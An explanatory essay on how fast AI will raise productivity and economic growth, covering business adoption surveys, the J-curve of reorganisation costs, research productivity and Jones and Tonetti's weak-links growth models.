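Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The company moves ten of them to redesigning its work, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten employees may have created a process worth more than the $1 million in lost output. A year later all 100 are back in production, and the new process lets them make $12 million. Measured productivity jumps by a third, though it is only 20% higher than at the start. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like the letter J.

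The J-curve makes disappointing figures hard to interpret. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. These firms may be at the bottom of the J, or AI may do little for them.

One way to tell is to look for the costs of reorganising. The payments company Ramp tracks the spending of more than 85,000 American businesses. In October 2026 the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI, and the top 1% had a median of $10,200, according to Inc. Russia. The overall median is less than the price of one ordinary chatbot subscription. Ramp's figures don't include the staff time spent redesigning work, but they suggest that most companies have not yet reached the dip, let alone the rise that should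 follow.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt it widely is diffusion. Fast invention does not guarantee fast diffusion, because law firms have to change their habits however quickly the model was built. Narayanan adds in slides for a talk that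 testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

Many people came to see AI as a normal technology because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replied that such people might not have understood the thesis, and that one product is a poor reason to change one's mind about where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't undermine the thesis, because they are feats of invention and provide little evidence about how quickly law firms change.

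Evidence of rapid, deep change inside ordinary organisations would count against them. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's AI research within six months. But Anthropic is hardly typical, because it invents the model, builds the tools and uses them itself, so it doesn't have to persuade a customer to adopt them.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI can help redesign a factory and teach the foreman how to run it, which electric motors could not do. This is the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. For example, it can map how an order moves through a company, propose a shorter route, write the software and answer each employee's questions about it.

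Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* summarises a report for which Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of the company's American business customers. The most valuable uses of AI almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, and handing out licences and waiting rarely achieved much. One company tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process, but the reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards. A more capable AI might have designed a better process, but the reviewers would still have had to accept it. Anthropic's customers are not a representative sample of businesses, though Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how hard its products are to adopt.

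AI can supply knowledge more easily than it can obtain people's consent. In the experiment with 515 start-ups, studying how other companies had reorganised around AI was enough to raise revenue. An AI that could pick the right examples for each company might spread that benefit cheaply.

New firms can avoid the argument with the reviewers because they have no old process to defend, but they start small. If they hold 0.1% of a market and double their share every year, they need about nine years to reach half of it. Doubling nine times in a row is exceptional, and it is harder still where entrants need hospitals, licences or power lines. Established companies may copy them sooner, which would speed up adoption.

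Customers also need little new equipment to use AI for work done on a screen. A warehouse or a chemistry laboratory has to buy robots as well, which makes the comparison with electric motors much closer.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover use in any business function, which raised the figure sharply. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

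The Bureau then changed the wording again after an executive order by President Trump, asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" with a note that the old name was AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of businesses answering "yes" slipped to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, "yes" rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small fall in the overall share probably does not mean that companies gave up on AI. In the next survey, 25.0% of all businesses answered "yes".

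Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve. If everyone eventually adopts it, the simplest version is

Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where Y is the share of users, t is time in years, a places the curve in time and b sets its speed. The ratio of users to non-users then grows by the same factor, e^b, every year.

This factor was about 1.70 a year for the Census Bureau's older question and about 1.66 for the newer one. AI models improved greatly over those three years, but the pace of business adoption hardly changed. If that pace continues, half of American businesses will use AI by late 2028 and 80% by autumn 2031. This is only an extrapolation, and some businesses may never adopt AI.

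Electric motors went from just under 5% of factory power to half in roughly 21 years, a factor of about 1.15 a year. On this measure, AI is spreading more than three times as fast. But the electricity figure is a share of all factory power, while the Census Bureau counts a business as an AI user even if one employee asked a chatbot one question. By that standard, a factory with a single electric motor would have counted as a user of electric power in 1899.

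### Counting users and measuring change

Other surveys give very different shares for AI adoption, depending on who responds and what they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights responses to the Census Bureau's survey by employment. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) includes a survey of individuals, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers former participants in a Goldman Sachs training programme.

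| Who | What counts as use | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, early October 2026 | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses weighted by employment, winter 2025–26 | The same | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| Ramp's business customers, October 2026 | Paying for an AI service | 56.8% | Inc. Russia |
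| Firms in an international executive survey, 2026 revision | The firm uses AI | 78% | Orrell |
| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 | The business uses AI | 86% | The Tribune |

People can argue that AI is spreading slowly by quoting the first row, or quickly by quoting the last. None of the rows measures how much production has changed.

The few measures of how deeply businesses use AI are much lower. Only 15% of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully built AI into their core operations. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov's survey used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, close to the share of factory power that came from electric motors in 1899. Even if AI doubled what an executive achieved in those hours, it would raise the week's output by less than 4%. The comparison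 is loose, since executives are not typical workers and an agent can work for hours after a short instruction.

In the revised version of the survey, executives expected AI to add 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, up from an estimated 0.2 points a year over the previous three. Such forecasts deserve some caution, although businesses have predicted their own adoption well. In early 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, which proved about right, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

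Companies would learn more by measuring what they produce than by counting hours saved, because a saved hour adds to output only if somebody uses it to make or sell more. In a Wharton survey reported by Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem* (2026), 20% of departments said they had fully transformed their workflows with AI. Among managers whose departments measure the returns, 40% track hours saved per employee, while only 27% track new revenue from products and services that use AI.

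## Would a flood of new ideas make the economy grow faster?

US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. Electricity, engines, computer chips and the internet all arrived in that time without raising that rate, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). One pessimistic explanation he mentions is that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI will merely keep it at 2% for a while longer.

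### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Steady growth has required more and more research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) with a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate / effective researchers.

Chipmakers kept Moore's law going for more than four decades, but by the end they needed about 18 times the research effort of 1971, so each unit of effort achieved about an eighteenth as much. Effort here means the number of effective researchers, which is research spending divided by a researcher's wage, so it also covers equipment.

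To see what this means for a sudden supply of AI researchers, write the growth rate of ideas as

growth = δ × H × A^(−β),

where *A* is the stock of ideas, *H* is the number of effective researchers and δ (delta) is a constant. This is the equation Chan and colleagues use for AI software, with λ set to 1, and β has the same meaning. Estimates by Bloom and colleagues suggest a β of about 3 for the US economy. At that value, 2% growth continues only if research effort grows by 6% a year.

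Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten overnight, and effort then stays there. Growth jumps from 2% to 20% a year, but falls below 3% within ten years because the easier ideas run out. By then the stock of ideas has nearly doubled, which would have taken more than 30 years at the old pace. To hold growth at 20%, research effort would have to keep rising by about 60% a year.

### Patents that still pay

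Research productivity can fall because researchers have fewer ideas or because each idea adds less to growth. Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, so they cannot tell which has happened. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examines the two separately. It uses patents to measure ideas and matches them to Census Bureau records of all US private companies with employees from 1977 to 2021.

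In their data, R&D spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, which seems to support Bloom and colleagues. However, patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. That ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents.

Patents also became more responsive to R&D spending. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its R&D spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s it could expect about 40% more. These are correlations within companies over time, so they do not prove that the spending caused the patents.

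Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker over five years, and this link did not weaken over time. But Fort and colleagues found that the part of growth not explained by patents, employment, size or age was lower after 2002 than before. One possible reason is that companies now benefit less from one another's ideas. Regulation and market structure may also play a part.

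If Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers would run out of good ideas more slowly than a β of 3 implies. But more ideas would not remove whatever has been slowing all companies since 2002. Each company would also still get diminishing returns from its R&D. If the recent relationship between R&D and patents held far outside the range of the data, a company doing ten times as much R&D would get only about three times as many patents.

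Patents are an imperfect measure because many ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that those ideas could have become harder to find. AI might also make patents a worse measure. If an agent can draft a passable application for a few dollars, the number of patents could multiply without many more useful ideas.

Another study with Census data, *Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), found that manufacturers now earn a higher return on research but that the results become obsolete faster. Both can happen when one company's invention displaces another's. Suppose an AI-designed sensor brings its maker $10 million in profit, $8 million of which it takes from rivals whose sensors no longer sell. The industry's total profit rises by only $2 million, although customers also gain from better or cheaper sensors. A flood of AI research could therefore make some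 companies rich while raising economic growth much less.

### An economy with weak links

New ideas also have to get past the slow steps in the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper that they have revised several times. A weak link, in their sense, is a task that limits total output however well the other tasks go. As in Benjamin Jones's model, companies use people or machines for a task, whichever is cheaper, and a high output of one task makes up only poorly for a low output of another. The other main assumptions are:

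- Production needs a fixed set of tasks, and all of them are essential. New inventions change how a task gets done, as when a tractor replaces an ox, but do not add tasks.
- Machines improve faster than people do.
- Research needs the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so the two become automated together.

The strength of the bottlenecks depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which serves the same role as θ in Benjamin Jones's model. A lower σ means tighter bottlenecks, and at σ = 1 or above output has no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which is a tighter bottleneck than Benjamin Jones reports for the median research field, equivalent to σ = 0.5.

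There is reasonable evidence that σ is below 1. Studies of how easily companies substitute machines for workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still, because those studies also count tasks that switch from people to machines. Computers' share of national income also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would probably have risen.

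### What infinite software would add

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. In the model, output is then multiplied by

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of GDP. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that a person can do at a computer, and assume that it makes up a third of GDP. The formula gives these gains:

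| σ | Infinite software | Infinite output of all computer-based work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The software result covers an endless supply of what software already does. AI agents also take over work that people do now, such as answering customers or planning experiments, so they are closer to the case in the last column. Even a gain of 19% would be large if it arrived within ten years, because it would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the usual rate. But the gain would happen only once. The calculation also leaves out any discoveries that the new software makes, which the model's simulations of the future include.

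### How much growth came from automation?

To set up those simulations, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how automation contributed to growth in the past. They divide the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people).

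For US private business since 1950, this comes to roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. Nearly all of it is due to machines getting better at the tasks they do.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The paper gives several estimates, because the share depends on what counts as automation. When a company first replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The benefit comes later, because the machine improves in a way the worker would not have.

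To account for that later benefit, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines keep improving but take over no new tasks. If machines had stopped taking over tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, because machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that further improvements hardly mattered. If they had stopped in 1987, the loss up to 2017 would have been about half in retail and software, 57% in car manufacturing and 20% in the computer industry. "Around half" is therefore a fair summary for several industries in recent decades, but too low for the whole period since 1950.

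The weakest part of this estimate is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. It put the automated share in private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, machines' lead over people could be as low as 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6, and automation might explain little of past growth.

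### Simulated growth paths

Both simulations start in 2020. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
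| 2030 | Little change | Growth above 6% |
| 2040 | Income about 3% above the old trend | Growth close to 10% |
| 2060 | Income 13% above the old trend | Income already infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |
| 2075 | Growth of 2.5% | – |

The faster path starts in 2020 at twice the usual growth rate, so its dates are more useful for showing how quickly income could rise than for predicting when it will. Once income becomes "infinite," the equations no longer describe a real economy, which would run short of energy or materials first.

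Growth speeds up in both cases because automation produces more ideas, and these ideas lead to more automation. The acceleration is slow because people still do some essential tasks, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks and never learned the rest, output would rise only by a factor of about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

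The figures have changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and projected income 19% above trend in 2060. By May, Charles Jones's slides showed growth on the faster path reaching 13% in 2040 rather than almost 10%.

The January version also contains the test closest to a flood of AI researchers. It adds a one-time, permanent 25% increase in research productivity to ordinary automation. After 20 years, income is 22% above the old trend, compared with 4% without the increase. This is a large effect from a modest improvement, and Amodei and others forecast speed-ups of five or ten times. The main simulations leave out any such extra increase because they automate research only as fast as everything else.

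### Models in which growth explodes

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) showed how automation could lead to much faster growth, in work that Jones and Tonetti build on. In most growth models, the number of people limits research. If machines can do all the research and all the production, the economy can make its own researchers:

1. Higher output pays for more machines.
2. More machines do more research.
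3. Better ideas make every machine more productive.
4. Output rises again, and by a larger percentage than before.

If people still have to do part of the research or production, that part can hold back the whole loop. Aghion and his co-authors also emphasised this limit, so their paper supports both sides of the debate.

GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, adds the decision to invest. Companies spend part of their output on chips and on training AI, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for the next round of investment. Investors who expect high growth therefore have a reason to build faster, which helps produce that growth. Jones and Tonetti cite Epoch AI among several groups whose models allow explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

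The same result is harder to reach by automating only AI research. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys this literature, describes the conditions as demanding. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a recent model in which, even with bottlenecks, growth becomes infinite at a finite date if automation advances fast enough.

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on the strength of the feedback. A simple version is

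dX/dt = g × X^Φ,

where *X* is income, *g* sets the initial growth rate and Φ (capital phi) measures the feedback. If Φ is below 1, growth slows unless something else, such as a rising population, sustains it. At exactly 1 it stays constant, and above 1 it accelerates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the same threshold for AI research. When Φ is above 1, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years. With the January estimates of Φ = 1.4 and initial growth of 1.4%, that takes about 178 years, so an "explosion" in this sense can be very slow.

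In the March version, Φ is 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer industry. The historical pattern led to explosive growth in the same economists' earlier draft, but now its growth rate would eventually approach 19% a year instead. That result is close to the threshold for explosive growth, which a rough formula from the March version puts at automating about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks a year. ChatGPT's estimate of the historical rate was 1.7%.

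### Where the two sides differ

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses the January paper to illustrate the dispute. AI researchers and executives expect AI to have a large effect on growth within decades or even years, while economists publish estimates such as 4% more output by 2040. Coey attributes the gap largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

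The Bayesian Investor blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts more weight on the speed of automation and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. It argues that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at every task growth requires, including physical work, because robots' software now learns in a general way and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so the data could hardly show such a change.

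That forecast requires automation to proceed at roughly 30 times its historical rate, because reducing the human share of tasks from 19% to 1% in four years would mean automating about half of the remaining tasks every year. The post's main evidence is METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, and the author simply claims that the trend extends to physical ones. Companies would also have to buy and install the robots, and earlier technologies took years or decades to spread.

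The post also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This seems too strong, because the same post predicts that shortages of things like energy will limit growth after 2030. If energy supply grows slowly, σ determines how much that holds back everything else, just as it does for slow human work.

The disagreement comes down to a few quantities:

| Quantity | Jones and Tonetti | The case for faster growth |
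|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7%, or about 4% on the faster path | About half, to meet the Bayesian Investor's date of 2030 |
| σ, how well tasks substitute for one another | 0.3 | Higher, or less important once machines do every essential task |
| Tasks that always need people | None, a vanishing share or about 3% | None that growth depends on |
| β, how quickly ideas get harder to find | 3 | Lower, if patents are a good measure of ideas |
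| When research becomes automated | Together with everything else | Possibly years earlier |

Some economists expect less growth over the next ten years than any of these models might suggest. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points, which would be more than half the average growth rate since 1950.

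GDP figures would be slow to settle some of these questions. In the simulation that continues past patterns, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep some. A departure from those patterns would show up much sooner in the automation rate, provided researchers had a more reliable way to measure it than asking a chatbot. If machines took over 10% of the remaining human tasks in a single year, the historical pattern would clearly no longer hold, even if GDP had barely moved.
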